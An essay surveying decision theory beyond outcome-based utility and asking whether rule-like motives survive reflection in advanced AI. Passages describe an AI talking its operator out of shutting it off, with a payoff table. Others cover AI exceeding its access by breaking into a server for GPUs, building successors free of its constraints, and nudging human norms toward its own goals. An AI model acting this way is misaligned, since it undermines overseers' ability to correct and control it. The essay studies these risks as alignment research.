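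Demski also objects to the requirement that a computer could work out the utility of any world. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that checks each day for a press will never finish if there isn't one, so no program can compute this utility for every world. The agent can still estimate the expected utility. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will eventually press the button, the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and it can lower that estimate as days go by without a press. A vow never to lie has the same structure for an agent that might live forever, because a single lie would break the vow but no finite record of honesty could prove that the agent kept it.

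This solves less than it seems to. Demski notes that if waiting has some benefit, an agent of the kind he favours could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will press it eventually. A reviewer commenting on the same page accepts that tying utility to physics is a real problem but finds the case for Jeffrey's framework weak, because Demski doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how their desirabilities should change with experience. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utilities that no program can compute. Demski's argument still seems right about people, since it is much easier to believe that the seller has an attitude to "I lied to him" than that she has a score for every arrangement of matter.

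### What would have happened

Ann and Bob both need a kidney, and a hospital has only one. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to either of them, even if they don't mind who gets it. Ordinary expected utility can't represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the coin toss can't have a higher expected utility than the better of the two outcomes.

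Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting value depend on what would have happened. Their basic possibilities are lists of worlds. The first is the actual world, the second is the world that would be actual if some supposition were true, and so on for further suppositions. Probability and utility apply to whole lists, and Jeffrey's averaging works as before.

Suppose saving either Ann or Bob is worth 10, plus 2 if the other would have got the kidney had a coin toss gone the other way. If the hospital gives Bob the kidney outright, the result is worth 10. If it tosses a coin and Bob wins, the result is worth 12, because Ann would have won on tails. The result is also worth 12 if Ann wins, so the coin toss is worth 12.

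The philosopher John Broome proposes instead adding the word "fair" to the description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson think this leaves out what makes the lottery fair. In their version, the fairness lies in a relation between what happened and what could have happened, though they admit this doesn't explain why the relation should matter morally.

The same device can represent regret, and can reproduce the choices in Allais's two problems that puzzled decision theorists. Suppose someone values money dollar for dollar, except that winning nothing is worse by r dollars when the other choice would have guaranteed a prize. In the first problem, she chooses between a sure 2,400 dollars and a lottery with an average prize of 2,409 dollars and one losing ticket in a hundred. Regret lowers the lottery's value to 2,409 − 0.01r, so she takes the sure 2,400 if r is more than 900. In the second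 problem, neither option guarantees a prize, so r does not apply. She takes a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, worth 825, over a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, worth 816.

This approach gives up two assumptions of expected utility theory. *Separability*, a general form of Independence, requires that the value of what happens on heads not depend on what would have happened on tails. *Ethical actualism* is the view that only what actually happens matters. The economist Paul Samuelson appealed to actualism to defend separability, arguing that since the coin can't land both ways, the result on one side shouldn't "contaminate" the choice on the other. Bradley and Stefánsson show that neither assumption implies the other. For example, someone violates actualism but not separability if, even after the coin has landed heads, she cares whether Bob would have got the kidney on tails, and cares to the same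 degree whoever gets it on heads.

They also argue that expected utility theory, stated in their terms, makes unreasonable demands on beliefs. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. If I learn that I would win by opening the left box, I can infer that I would lose by opening the right one. The theory requires me to treat these two facts as independent. A defender could restrict the theory to cases without such connections, but then it would no longer cover the choices in dispute.

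The remaining conditions are still demanding. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must satisfy the averaging condition. They must also satisfy *impartiality*, which ties them to probabilities. Suppose A and B are incompatible propositions that are equally desirable, and C is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. If "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable for one such C, they must be equally desirable for every such C, as they would be if A and B were equally probable. Committees with gaps in their preferences violate completeness. A seller who wouldn't accept any chance of lying for any profit violates continuity, so counterfactual desirability can't represent absolute rules, although it can represent concerns about fairness and regret.

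Bradley and Stefánsson's model also needs facts about what would have happened. In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek criticises the view that there is a specific number of heads a coin would have shown if someone had tossed it a thousand times, which he attributes to Bradley and Stefánsson, among others. The kidney case seems to avoid this problem, because the hospital's rule settles who would have won on tails. But if the seller wonders whether the buyer would still have bought the car had she told him the truth, there may be no fact about this for her to regret. Bradley and Stefánsson mention a more general version of their model that doesn't assume such questions always have an answer. *Desirability of Conditionals* (Stefánsson 2016) separately concludes that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to that of factual propositions.

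### Liberty and the off switch

Suppose two sellers each truthfully tell a buyer that the car has no faults. One would have lied if there had been a fault, though she never thought of lying. The two histories are alike, but many buyers would rather deal with the other seller. Liberty also depends on what would have happened. If two tenants spend a quiet evening at home, and a landlord has locked one in without her noticing, only the other was free to leave.

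A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* uses this idea to define consequentialist preferences more exactly. Let π be a policy, d(π) the history that results when the agent follows it, and v a score for histories. A preference over policies is then consequentialist if it has the form

u(π) = v(d(π))

A u of this form depends on the policy only through what happens. The two sellers' policies produce the same history and differ only in a situation that never arose, so no such u can distinguish them.

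The commenter applies the point to an AI's off switch. Steven Byrnes had suggested that wanting to be able to turn an AI off is a preference over histories, in which "I press the switch and the AI turns off" ranks above "I press the switch and the AI stays on". The commenter replied that this preference requires only that the press and the shutdown coincide, which an AI could arrange by manipulating the person. We want the shutdown to depend on the person's choice.

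Suppose an operator is about to switch off an AI that gets 3 points for finishing its task. It gets a further 10 points if it meets one of three conditions:

- Coincidence: it turns off if she presses the switch and stays on if she doesn't.
- Dependence on the press: it would turn off if she pressed the switch.
- Dependence on the wish: it would turn off if, before it spoke to her, she wanted it off.

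| What the AI does | Coincidence | Dependence on the press | Dependence on the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her turn it off | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disables the switch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Talks her out of pressing | 13 | 13 | 3 |

The first condition rewards manipulation, as the commenter argued. The second does too, even though it is a counterfactual, because the switch still works after the AI has talked the operator out of using it. Only the third removes the incentive. It also applies when the operator wants to leave the AI running, since an AI that would talk her out of any change of mind still loses the 10 points. The commenter's wording covers changes to a person's "choices or desires", and the difference between the two matters here. A designer would still have to stop the AI from shaping the operator's desires before the moment at which the condition takes them as given.

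Byrnes answered that one could score whole histories from outside, giving low scores to any that contain manipulation. The commenter thought this might work but saw a self-reference problem, because a complete history includes the AI's own reasoning. If the best history is one in which the AI runs some simple program, an AI that finds that program by searching through all programs is not itself running it. Byrnes ended up undecided about whether histories are enough, but said the concept he had in mind for his own proposal involves causality, counterfactuals and self-reference.

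### Preferences in a language

Computer scientists have gone further and made utility depend on the language in which an agent describes the world. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) attaches utility to *situations*. A situation is a consistent description that includes, for every statement in the language, either that statement or its negation. If the language only has statements about who makes which move, the result is ordinary game theory. A richer language can also describe what people believe, so utility can depend on those beliefs.

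In one of their examples, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will be a surprise.

| | Alice expects a proposal | Alice doesn't expect one |
|---|---|---|
| Bob proposes | 0 | 1 |
| Bob waits | 1 | 0 |

Whether a stable plan exists can depend on how finely the language describes her expectations. Suppose she knows Bob's plan, and "expects" means "is certain". If he is sure to propose, she expects it, so he would rather wait. If there is any chance that he won't, she doesn't expect it, so he would rather propose, and therefore no plan is stable. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that language-based games may have no *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own. If the language instead includes the probability α that she assigns to a proposal, proposing can be worth 1 − α to Bob and waiting α. Deciding by a fair coin toss is then stable, because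 the two options are equally good when α = 1/2.

In another of their examples, people don't want to confirm low expectations and lose 6 if they behave as badly as others expect. If the car seller were like this, deceiving a buyer who expects her to cheat would be worth 10 − 6 = 4, less than the 6 she earns by disclosing, so she would be honest. She would still cheat a buyer who trusts her, because that would be worth the full 10.

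A coarse language can also explain choices that look like regret. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, apply it to a version of Allais's problem with prizes in the millions. Let one million dollars be worth 1, five million 3 and nothing −10. A gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing is worth 1.09, which is better than a sure million. But someone who thinks in words may treat the 1 per cent as "a slight chance", which she counts as 2.5 per cent, and the 89 per cent as "likely", which she counts as 90. The gamble is then worth

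0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.025 × 10 = 0.95

and she prefers the sure million. When the choice is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, both chances are "unlikely", so she goes for the bigger prize. (Her weights in the first gamble add up to 102.5 per cent, which isn't how probabilities should behave.)

Someone who judges gambles by descriptions such as "a slight chance of nothing" can make Allais's choices without caring what might have been. An experiment could distinguish her from someone who feels regret. If the chance of winning nothing rises from 1 to 4 per cent, and the chance of winning one million falls by the same amount, she still sees "a slight chance" of nothing and the gamble is worth the same to her, while the regretful person's expected regret quadruples. Similarly, a seller who thinks in words would treat a statement with a 4 per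 cent chance of being false like one with a 1 per cent chance, but would become much more careful above 5 per cent.

### The same money in other words

If people care about descriptions, changing the words should change what they do even when the money stays the same. Capraro and colleagues review many experiments in which this happens. People cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People refuse more often when refusing is described as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is described as "reducing the proposer's payoff".

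In the *trade-off game*, one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people choose the unequal division if the experimenters call it "more generous", and more choose the equal one if they call it "more fair". People seem to know that wording has this effect. According to *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), when recipients could choose the instructions for the person dividing the money, a significant proportion picked wording that was likely to earn them more.

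Not all of these effects are reliable. Krupka and Weber found that people share more when they take money than when they give it. Some other experiments found the same effect, but four that Capraro and colleagues cite failed to replicate it. Wording can also give players information about what others will do. A player who hears "Wall Street" may defect to protect herself because she expects the other player to defect, which is an outcome-based reason. The trade-off game is better evidence because only one person chooses, so she has no one else's choice to predict.

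Adding an option can have a similar effect to changing the wording. The economist John List gave one person 10 dollars and another 5, and let the first give the second up to 5. About 70 per cent gave something, and the most common gift was 2.50. When the first person could also take a dollar, the peak at 2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. The option to take therefore changed some people's preference from giving to keeping. People in Krupka and Weber's study rated giving nothing as much less inappropriate when taking was possible, which may explain the change.

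Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility can't depend only on outcomes, by which they mean how much money each person gets. The evidence against that kind of utility function is strong. It is weaker against an agent who cares only about outcomes in a wider sense, which can include her reputation and how she will feel. The evidence also doesn't show that people follow firm rules, since someone with a settled rule of fairness would apply it whatever the experimenter called the options. In the trade-off game, people seem to hold several moral ideas at once, and the label affects which one they act on.

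One formula that covers these cases replaces Krupka and Weber's rating of what others approve of with a personal one:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μP(a)

The first term is the value of the money, as in their formula, P(a) is how right the person thinks the act is, and μ is how much she cares about doing right. Her own rating of an act can differ from most people's. A vegan may know that most people would approve of a 5-dollar steak and still pay 10 dollars for a vegan meal. A change in wording can change P without changing the money. Researchers can check this by asking people what they think is right under each wording. In the dictator game, where one person divides money with a stranger who has no say, changes in these opinions account for changes in giving.

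### What counts, and how much

Someone who says "I disclosed the fault because he would have been stranded on the motorway" gives a reason, which is more than a ranking of acts. In *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017), Franz Dietrich and Christian List represent a moral theory by its reasons. Their *reasons structure* has two parts. The first is a list, for each context K, of the properties that count in that context. The second is a weighing relation, which ranks bundles of properties. If N(x, K) is the bundle of relevant properties that option x has in K, the theory permits x exactly when

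N(x, K) ≥ N(y, K) for every available option y

In the car sale, suppose the relevant properties are the profit and whether the seller lies. Disclosure has the bundle {profit 6}, and deception has {profit 10, lie}. An honest seller's weighing relation ranks the first bundle above the second, so disclosure is the only option she may choose.

Consequentialising turns nearly every theory into a ranking of outcomes. Dietrich and List's representation keeps apart theories that differ in which properties they count:

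- A seller who counts only profit and whether the buyer ends up deceived uses properties that each option has whatever else is available. On their classification, this is a consequentialist structure.
- Sen's party guest won't take the most comfortable chair. Whether a chair is the most comfortable depends on the other chairs, so he uses a property that relates an option to its context, and his structure isn't consequentialist.
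- A seller who thinks lying matters when she deals with customers but not when she plays poker has a list that changes with the context. Dietrich and List call theories of this kind relativist, and those with a single list universalist.

They also distinguish theories that count one property from those that count several, and agent-neutral theories from agent-relative ones. Two theories can permit the same acts in every context and still have different reasons structures. The seller who fears a lawsuit and the seller who thinks the buyer is entitled to the truth are an example, as long as every lie risks a lawsuit. This answers the notational consequentialisers, who hold that theories with the same verdicts differ only in notation. But the answer depends on how we describe the options. If we write "the most comfortable chair available" into the option, the property that matters to the guest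 no longer depends on the context, and he becomes a consequentialist again.

### What a rich language excludes

Most of these formalisms can represent the seller who is honest only about cars with odd number plates as easily as a utility function over histories can. In Jeffrey's theory, she can assign high desirability to "the plate is odd and I disclose" and low desirability to "the plate is odd and I deceive". The theory's averaging condition restricts how she ranks vaguer statements against more specific ones, but it allows this policy.

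Bradley and Stefánsson recognize this danger. They defend their extension as principled because it adds only one kind of proposition, counterfactuals, to handle both fairness and regret, and still requires all preferences to satisfy Jeffrey's conditions. These restrictions limit the theory's form more than its content, since they would also allow the bonus of 2 in the kidney case to be −2. The theory makes predictions only once the bonus is fixed. Someone with a bonus of 2, for example, should value a fair die as much as a fair coin and see no point in tossing a two-headed coin.

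Language-based preferences and reasons structures can exclude much more, because options with the same description must be treated alike. Suppose sales differ in three yes-or-no features: whether the buyer asks about faults, whether he is a friend, and whether the plate is odd. There are eight types of sale, and a seller who either discloses or deceives in each type could follow any of 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Only 8 of those patterns depend on at most one feature. If we know that only the buyer's asking could matter to her, we can watch one sale where he asks and one where he doesn't, and predict what she does in the other six types. A short list of features also fits the number-plate seller, but it has the unusual implication that a new plate would change her behaviour.

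The predictions depend on choosing the list or the language before seeing the seller's choices. Capraro and colleagues suggest that sentiment analysis from computational linguistics could help to assign utilities to descriptions, so that some of the utilities would not be inferred from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. In a coarse language, the boundary of "a slight chance" also has to be fixed in advance, or it could be moved to fit the data. Lists that change with the context need limits too, because if what matters to the seller can differ freely among the eight types of sale, all 256 patterns are possible again.

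## Whether a mixed agent stays mixed

The seller has twice had the option of taking a pill that would remove her honesty, and her choice depended on how the model scored her later self. People can't buy such a pill, but they can slowly change their motives by choosing their company or talking themselves out of a scruple. An AI system might be able to edit its own code or build a successor. An agent's motives have *stability under reflection* if the agent would keep them when able to examine and change them. Some people who think about advanced AI doubt that mixed motives have this property, and expect the outcome-based part to take over as an agent becomes more capable.

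### Competition between agents

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, uses "impure consequentialism" to mean having both preferences about the future and preferences of other kinds. He strongly expects very capable AI to have some preferences about the future, because the best way to get ambitious things done is to want them done. He thinks this also makes such systems dangerous, since nearly any long-term aim gives an agent a reason to gather power. But he thinks the same system could have other preferences too, and he answers three arguments that it would lose them.

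One argument is that agents who care only about outcomes will outcompete the rest, since they accept any plan that works. Byrnes replies that an agent needs only enough concern for outcomes to win once, because it can then stop rivals from appearing. He uses the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who, like everyone else, cared about more than outcomes. Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann could prevent any other AI from ever existing.

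This reply relies on his expectation that a single AI will dominate. It doesn't help a car seller with forty competitors. If a dishonest rival makes 10 on each car and she makes 6, he can expand faster.

She may still earn more by keeping her rule if it brings her more customers. Suppose buyers recognise a dishonest seller with probability q and walk away. He then earns 10(1 − q) per buyer, which is less than 6 once q is above 0.4. Similarly, an agent known for pursuing its goals by any means may have trouble finding partners. Some rules also barely interfere with an agent's goals. Someone who wants to be rich loses few opportunities by refusing to commit murder, and he would gain little by working out the exact sum for which he would do it.

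But the need for partners also rewards a seller who is honest only with the buyers who would catch her. She earns 6q + 10(1 − q) per buyer, which is more than 6 whenever q is below 1. A firm rule does better only if buyers can tell what kind of person a seller is, not just whether she is lying to them now. People can do this to some extent, through reputation and long acquaintance, so competition should favour firm rules most where people know one another well. The advantage probably shrinks as honesty spreads, because buyers who rarely meet a cheat stop checking.

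### Competition inside one agent

Another argument is that concern for outcomes will displace an agent's other motives as the agent reflects. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. He complains that people talk about "optimization pressure" as if it acted on an agent from outside. In his view, a very capable agent optimises what it wants to optimise, by methods it wants to use. He also objects to the idea that an agent follows a rule grudgingly while searching for loopholes. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may use all her intelligence to be one.

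A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* answered that even an enthusiastic rule-follower in effect searches for loopholes, because she looks for plans that achieve all her aims without breaking the rule, though she sees them as just clever plans. The commenter compared a real non-consequentialist preference to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may be happy to let another person pick them up, and may want to get rid of the disgust if it becomes a nuisance. Similarly, an AI that objects to personally committing murder won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection, but an AI that wants more people to live will want its successor to want that too.

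The car seller can exploit this gap. If her rule is only that she doesn't lie, she can hire a salesman who does. After paying him a wage of 1, she gets 9 instead of 6. Byrnes suggests that people have a notion of responsibility that covers such cases. Someone who builds a robot to murder her friend is a bad friend, even though the robot does the killing. If the seller's rule is against any lie she brings about, the salesman's lie counts for −5, just as her own would, and hiring him is worth only 4. She can still refuse to lie in variant A, because she does nothing to bring about her colleague's lies. Such a rule can therefore extend to employees and successors without turning into a wish for fewer lies in general. It needs a definition of bringing something about, and Byrnes isn't sure that the ordinary notion would survive much philosophical scrutiny.

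Agents whose motives take turns also have a reason to make the current motive permanent. The seller gives honesty little weight in the office, where she plans to deceive, and more weight when she is facing the buyer. If someone offered her a pill in the office that fixed her weights as they are, she would take it. If she were offered the pill while facing the buyer, she would fix the higher weight on honesty instead. So the shifting is unstable, but the argument doesn't favour profit over honesty, because the weights she keeps depend on where she is when she is offered the pill.

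Training might also remove the rule-based part before the agent has reflected on anything. Developers select systems that earn high rewards, and if selection is pushed far enough, the highest reward may go to a system that explicitly pursues only reward. Byrnes finds this argument "real and scary" for the type of AI he expects, which would learn from reward much as the brain does. He is worried because designers usually base the reward on what a system visibly does. He thinks the human brain produces compassion and respect for norms through a different type of reward. If so, designers could probably find something similar, but he says the science is underdeveloped.

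Byrnes first presented all three arguments as possible reasons why Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expect pure consequentialism. Commenters objected that he had misread Yudkowsky, who may never have claimed that a capable AI's preferences must all concern the distant future. In his essay on coherent decisions, Yudkowsky assumes his characters' goals, and allows that someone could coherently value a feeling of certainty while choosing, which isn't an end state. Byrnes replied that he had attributed pure consequentialism to Yudkowsky only "as a strong default", and added a note to the post saying he might be misreading him. Whether the arguments are sound doesn't depend on whether Yudkowsky holds them, and the commenter who pressed this objection hardest also expects advanced AI to have mixed preferences.

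### When the norms themselves move

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes later described how an agent's concern for outcomes could prevail without the agent ever breaking a rule. The AI in this example has two kinds of motive, loosely modelled on human ones. It wants people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which by itself might lead it to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. So it also has motives closer to what philosophers call virtue, such as pride in acting well and respect for people's preferences and social norms.

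The AI doesn't administer the heroin because today's norms forbid it. But norms change, and an AI that talks to people affects how they change. Byrnes worries that the AI would unintentionally but inexorably move society, through many small steps, towards the future the AI prefers. He finds the virtue-like motive "more squishy and slippery" than the desire for an outcome, particularly because it depends on human desires that the AI can influence.

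The car trade could drift this way in very small steps. Suppose sellers must disclose any fault that costs more than 100 dollars to repair, but nobody minds if they exceed the limit by 5 per cent. Sellers who respect this norm and like money keep quiet about faults up to 105 dollars. If they all do it, 105 becomes the norm, and the next year they keep quiet up to about 110. After 48 years, they can keep quiet about a gearbox fault that costs 1,000 dollars to repair, though none of them has ever gone further than people tolerated at the time. None of them had to plan this, because each step made them money immediately. The drift needs only a steady incentive in one direction and too little resistance from buyers.

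Byrnes doubts that a desire not to manipulate people would provide the resistance, because whether people call something advice or manipulation depends partly on whether they approve of it. People who learn to change others' minds generally use the skill and think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI could likewise shift the norms while regarding its remarks as helpful advice. People also think of manipulation as interference with someone's free will. Byrnes argues that an AI that models people very accurately would find this idea less and less useful, since it would see that all their choices have causes, whether or not it intervenes. He admits that the combination of motives might turn out fine, but he wants one he can reason about more confidently.

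He compares his worry to a problem that AI safety researchers call the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If a rule blocks one harmful plan, the agent adopts the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover, as the seller did when she replaced a lie with a true but misleading statement. The rule itself doesn't change in that case, so a more careful rule can help. When the agent changes the rule, a more careful statement of today's norms helps only if the agent keeps following it after the norms have changed. Holding the seller to the 100-dollar limit forever would stop the drift, but it would also stop her from learning from the trade if it later came to a better view of what buyers deserve to know.

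Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, still wants much of the safety of AI systems to rest on motives that reject certain acts whatever their long-term results. In one essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that such motives leave more room for error than goals do. Extreme pursuit of a slightly wrong goal could ruin the future, whereas an aversion to seizing power only has to work in the dangerous situations the system meets. He would also prefer AI systems to have only the long-term goals they need to follow instructions safely, which would reduce the pressure on the rule. He concedes that a system with other long-term goals might still find the nearest unblocked strategy. Short-term goals may also cause problems, since sellers in the car trade who care only about this year's profit would produce the same drift.

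### Constraints and habits of thought

Some apparent rules may be easier to lose than others. In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and MacDermott discuss an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project. More GPUs, the chips used for such research, would help it, and it could break into a server that has some. They disagree about whether it would try.

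Gillen accepts that an AI could be stable while pursuing an outcome under a constraint that excludes all strategies of this type. The constraint would be as much a part of what it wants as the outcome. He expects that instilling the constraint would be about as hard as instilling the goal.

MacDermott instead imagines a system that has learned to do research by imitating people and combining their methods in new ways. It has no rule against breaking into servers, but it never considers doing so. He argues that knowing something is separate from using it to plan, and that a system can plan in some domains and not in others. For example, it might look several moves ahead in chess but only repeat jokes it has heard. A system can also become more effective by learning better patterns, without planning more. If two chess programs search through moves in the same way, but one evaluates positions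 very accurately and the other only crudely, the first will play much more like an agent that cares only about winning.

Gillen replies that research consists largely of overcoming obstacles that nobody has met before. A system trained to do research would learn, over thousands of varied cases, to notice what it lacks and look for ways to get it. A shortage of GPUs would be another such case. He claims he could find, in any truly novel project, more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the plan to obtain GPUs does.

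MacDermott doubts that a general habit of searching for useful knowledge would retrieve everything the system knows. For example, some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name. He also imagines training a capable research system to favour the style of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known AI researcher. He expects this to change which ideas the system considers without giving it a new goal, so some effective strategies would never occur to it.

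Gillen agrees that things other than goals affect what an agent does, but he expects many of them to wear off. After six months of reading other people's research, a research system might notice that it rarely has certain types of ideas, and then practise having them. If it *wanted* to work like Schmidhuber, though, it could plausibly keep doing so even after discovering that this made its research worse.

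Two honest sellers could differ in the same way. One has never thought of hiding a fault. After losing her third sale in a week, she asks herself what her rivals are doing differently and realizes that they hide faults. The other thought of it years ago and doesn't want to do it, so learning that her rivals do it gives her no new reason to copy them. A default policy could describe both sellers' behavior until that week.

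MacDermott proposes an experiment to test a small version of the dispute. Researchers would train a model to carry out a complicated procedure, then train it to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains that word. They would then examine the model's internal workings to see whether it had modified the procedure or learned to bypass it. He is more than 80 per cent confident that a model would usually bypass it. Gillen came to agree when the response is a single word, but not for longer stretches of behaviour.

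A bypass would show only that a narrow exception can exist alongside a general planner. To find out whether exceptions last, researchers could train a system on long projects in which certain harmless methods never appear, without penalising those methods, and then give it projects that it can finish only by using them. If it keeps failing without trying them, even with plenty of time to study its failures, that would support MacDermott. If it soon discovers them, that would support Gillen. His view also implies that a system that wants to avoid those methods should keep avoiding them after it has thought of them. Researchers would need to test this separately, because a system that never thinks of a method can behave for a long time like one that thinks of it and refuses to use it.

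### Plans and promises

An agent that keeps promises because they are promises must let its past affect its choices. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether an agent should do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general difficulty as a series of choices that serves a person badly, even though each one seems to serve her well.

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito works through an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A man can refuse an addictive drug or try it. If he tries it, he must later choose between stopping while it is still harmless and carrying on. At the start, he most wants to try the drug and then stop, and least wants to become an addict. By the time he faces the second choice, the drug has changed his preferences, and he would rather carry on.

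A promise can have the same structure. Suppose a buyer will pay today if the seller promises to fit a new gearbox next week.

| Path through the decision tree | The drug | The promise |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at the start | No drug | No sale, worth 0 |
| Begin, then follow the plan | Pleasure without addiction | She fits the gearbox and is left with 6 |
| Begin, then abandon the plan | Addiction | She does nothing and is left with 10 |

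A myopic chooser does whatever looks best at each point, so he tries the drug and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and declines. A resolute chooser tries the drug and stops, because that was his plan.

If the seller looks only ahead, she will do nothing once she has the money. A buyer who knows this won't pay, so she gets 0. A sophisticated seller might pay a lawyer 1 for a contract that forces her to do the work, which leaves her with 5. A resolute seller promises to do the work, does it and gets 6. Unlike the man, who doesn't want to become an addict when he starts, the seller would be glad from the start to take the money and do nothing. Keeping the promise is her best plan only because the buyer can predict whether she will keep it.

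Hammond based an argument for expected utility on the idea of ignoring the past. He assumed that at any point in a decision tree, the agent chooses as she would if the tree began there. Someone with the preferences Allais described would then abandon her plan partway through the two-stage draw. To ignore the past and still carry out her plans in every tree, she would have to give up these preferences and satisfy Independence.

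The assumption seems to rule out keeping a promise for its own sake. Suppose two sellers must each decide next week whether to fit a gearbox, and only one promised to fit it. If they ignore the past and have the same preferences, they must make the same choice. Counting a broken promise as part of the outcome would let them choose differently, but if outcomes can include anything, the assumption excludes very little.

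In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina replied that a risk a person has already borne can still matter after it is over, just as lunch still affects how hungry one is in the afternoon. Suppose giving a kidney to Ann outright is worth 10, while tossing a coin between her and Bob is worth 12. The hospital tosses the coin and Ann wins. If the hospital ignores the past, giving her the kidney is worth 10 again and another toss is worth 12, so it tosses again and never stops. If Bob's lost chance still counts, giving Ann the kidney is worth 12, and the hospital has no reason to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson extend the debate about consistency over time from risk attitudes to preferences for fairness.

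People sometimes ignore past chances when they judge what is fair. Suppose household A already holds ten of the twenty tickets in a lottery, and someone must divide the other ten, which are blue, between A and household B. Most people give all the blue tickets to B, to make the chances equal. But if they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and can divide the blue tickets again, most prefer to split them evenly. On Machina's view, A has had its chance and lost, so B could fairly keep all ten. These people care about fairness but judge it afresh at each point, so they abandon their earlier plan.

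The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice instead. He argued that sticking to a plan can be rational because a person's earlier and later selves both gain from being able to rely on plans. This gives the seller a good reason to keep her promise if she will need buyers to trust her again, but it is less convincing for her last sale before she retires. She already has the money, keeping her word leaves her 4 worse off, and she has nothing more to gain from the plan. Other philosophers, including Gustafsson (2022) in *Money-Pump Arguments*, reject the approach.

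The seller could avoid this difficulty by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake. If breaking one counts for −5, doing nothing is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her, so she prefers to fit the gearbox, which is worth 6. A buyer who can read her motives will pay her. An outcome-based seller who expects to meet such buyers therefore has a reason to become a mixed agent by acquiring this value, although some philosophers would call it bad faith to change one's aims on such grounds. Once she has the value, she also has a reason to keep it. Suppose that after the buyer has paid, someone offers her a pill that would restore her old motives. She foresees that she would then break her promise, which by her current values is worth 5 rather than 6, so she refuses the pill.

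### How far the human example goes

Nearly everyone seems to care about both outcomes and rules, including very capable people like von Neumann. This is good evidence that a mixture can last for a lifetime in an agent that plans, argues and thinks about its own motives. It also isn't obvious that people who care only about gathering resources end up controlling most of them, since many rich people also care about other things, such as golf.

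The human example is weaker evidence about agents that can change themselves at will. A person who regrets a scruple may need years to lose it, and will probably meet disapproval along the way. She also depends on other people, who are about as clever as she is and can often tell what she is like. These conditions help preserve her rules, but they need not hold for a powerful AI. People also die before slow changes go very far. The car sellers' norm took 48 years to reach the gearbox, which is longer than most careers. Byrnes says it may not be so crazy to accept that his argument about shifting norms applies to humans too.

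Ordinary planning gives some reason to think that a mixed agent can stay mixed. Byrnes argues that a person's larger aim stays active in the background while she works on part of a plan. For example, someone with ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out won't put it in a hot dryer, because she still cares how she looks. One of his readers replied that people sometimes get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that they usually notice afterwards and do better next time. A rule could stay active in the same way, although someone who benefits from breaking it may not feel that anything has gone wrong.

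It is also hard to tell how much of the human mixture consists of rules. The commenter who compared rules to disgust at insects describes his own integrity and loyalty mainly as concern for how others end up. He adds some soft rules, such as not crossing people's privacy boundaries, because he might otherwise talk himself into harmful plans. If most people are like him, they stay honest because honesty serves something else they want, and they might stop if they found that they could trust their own calculations.

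People sometimes choose which aversions to keep. Medical students have to get over their reluctance to cut into a body, and they are usually glad when they have. They could also try to get over their reluctance to lie to patients, which would make some conversations much easier, but they don't normally see that reluctance as a problem.

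## Whether wishes to do something are wishes for an outcome

Someone who stays reluctant to lie however much she reflects on it may still be reluctant because she wants some result, such as a good reputation. Vladimir Slepnev thinks some human wishes are not wishes for a result, and gives three examples in *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*. Someone who wants to climb a mountain doesn't want anyone to put her on top of it, or to give her the feeling of having climbed it. Someone at play cares mostly about the process. And when Slepnev wants to respect other people's wishes, he doesn't really know what end result he is aiming for, though he can say what he is willing and unwilling to do. Explaining such wishes by their results seems to him like a lot of work just to get permission for what he already wants to do.

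Slepnev expected readers to object that wishes to do something can make a person repeat the same activity over and over. His example is a character by the novelist Greg Egan who spends thousands of hours carving table legs and makes himself forget the last time so that he can enjoy the next. Slepnev answers that wishes for outcomes also have strange results when taken to extremes, since someone set on maximising happiness might end up with vats of happy goo. If nobody takes them that far, both kinds of wish could have a place in a good future.

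One reader replied that going in circles is bad only for someone who cares exclusively about where things end up, which isn't true of the restaurant customer who enjoys making the waiter run. Most of us would still pity the carver, but that may be because we would also like to learn from our work, remember it and have something to show for it. A person can have those wishes as well as a wish to carve.

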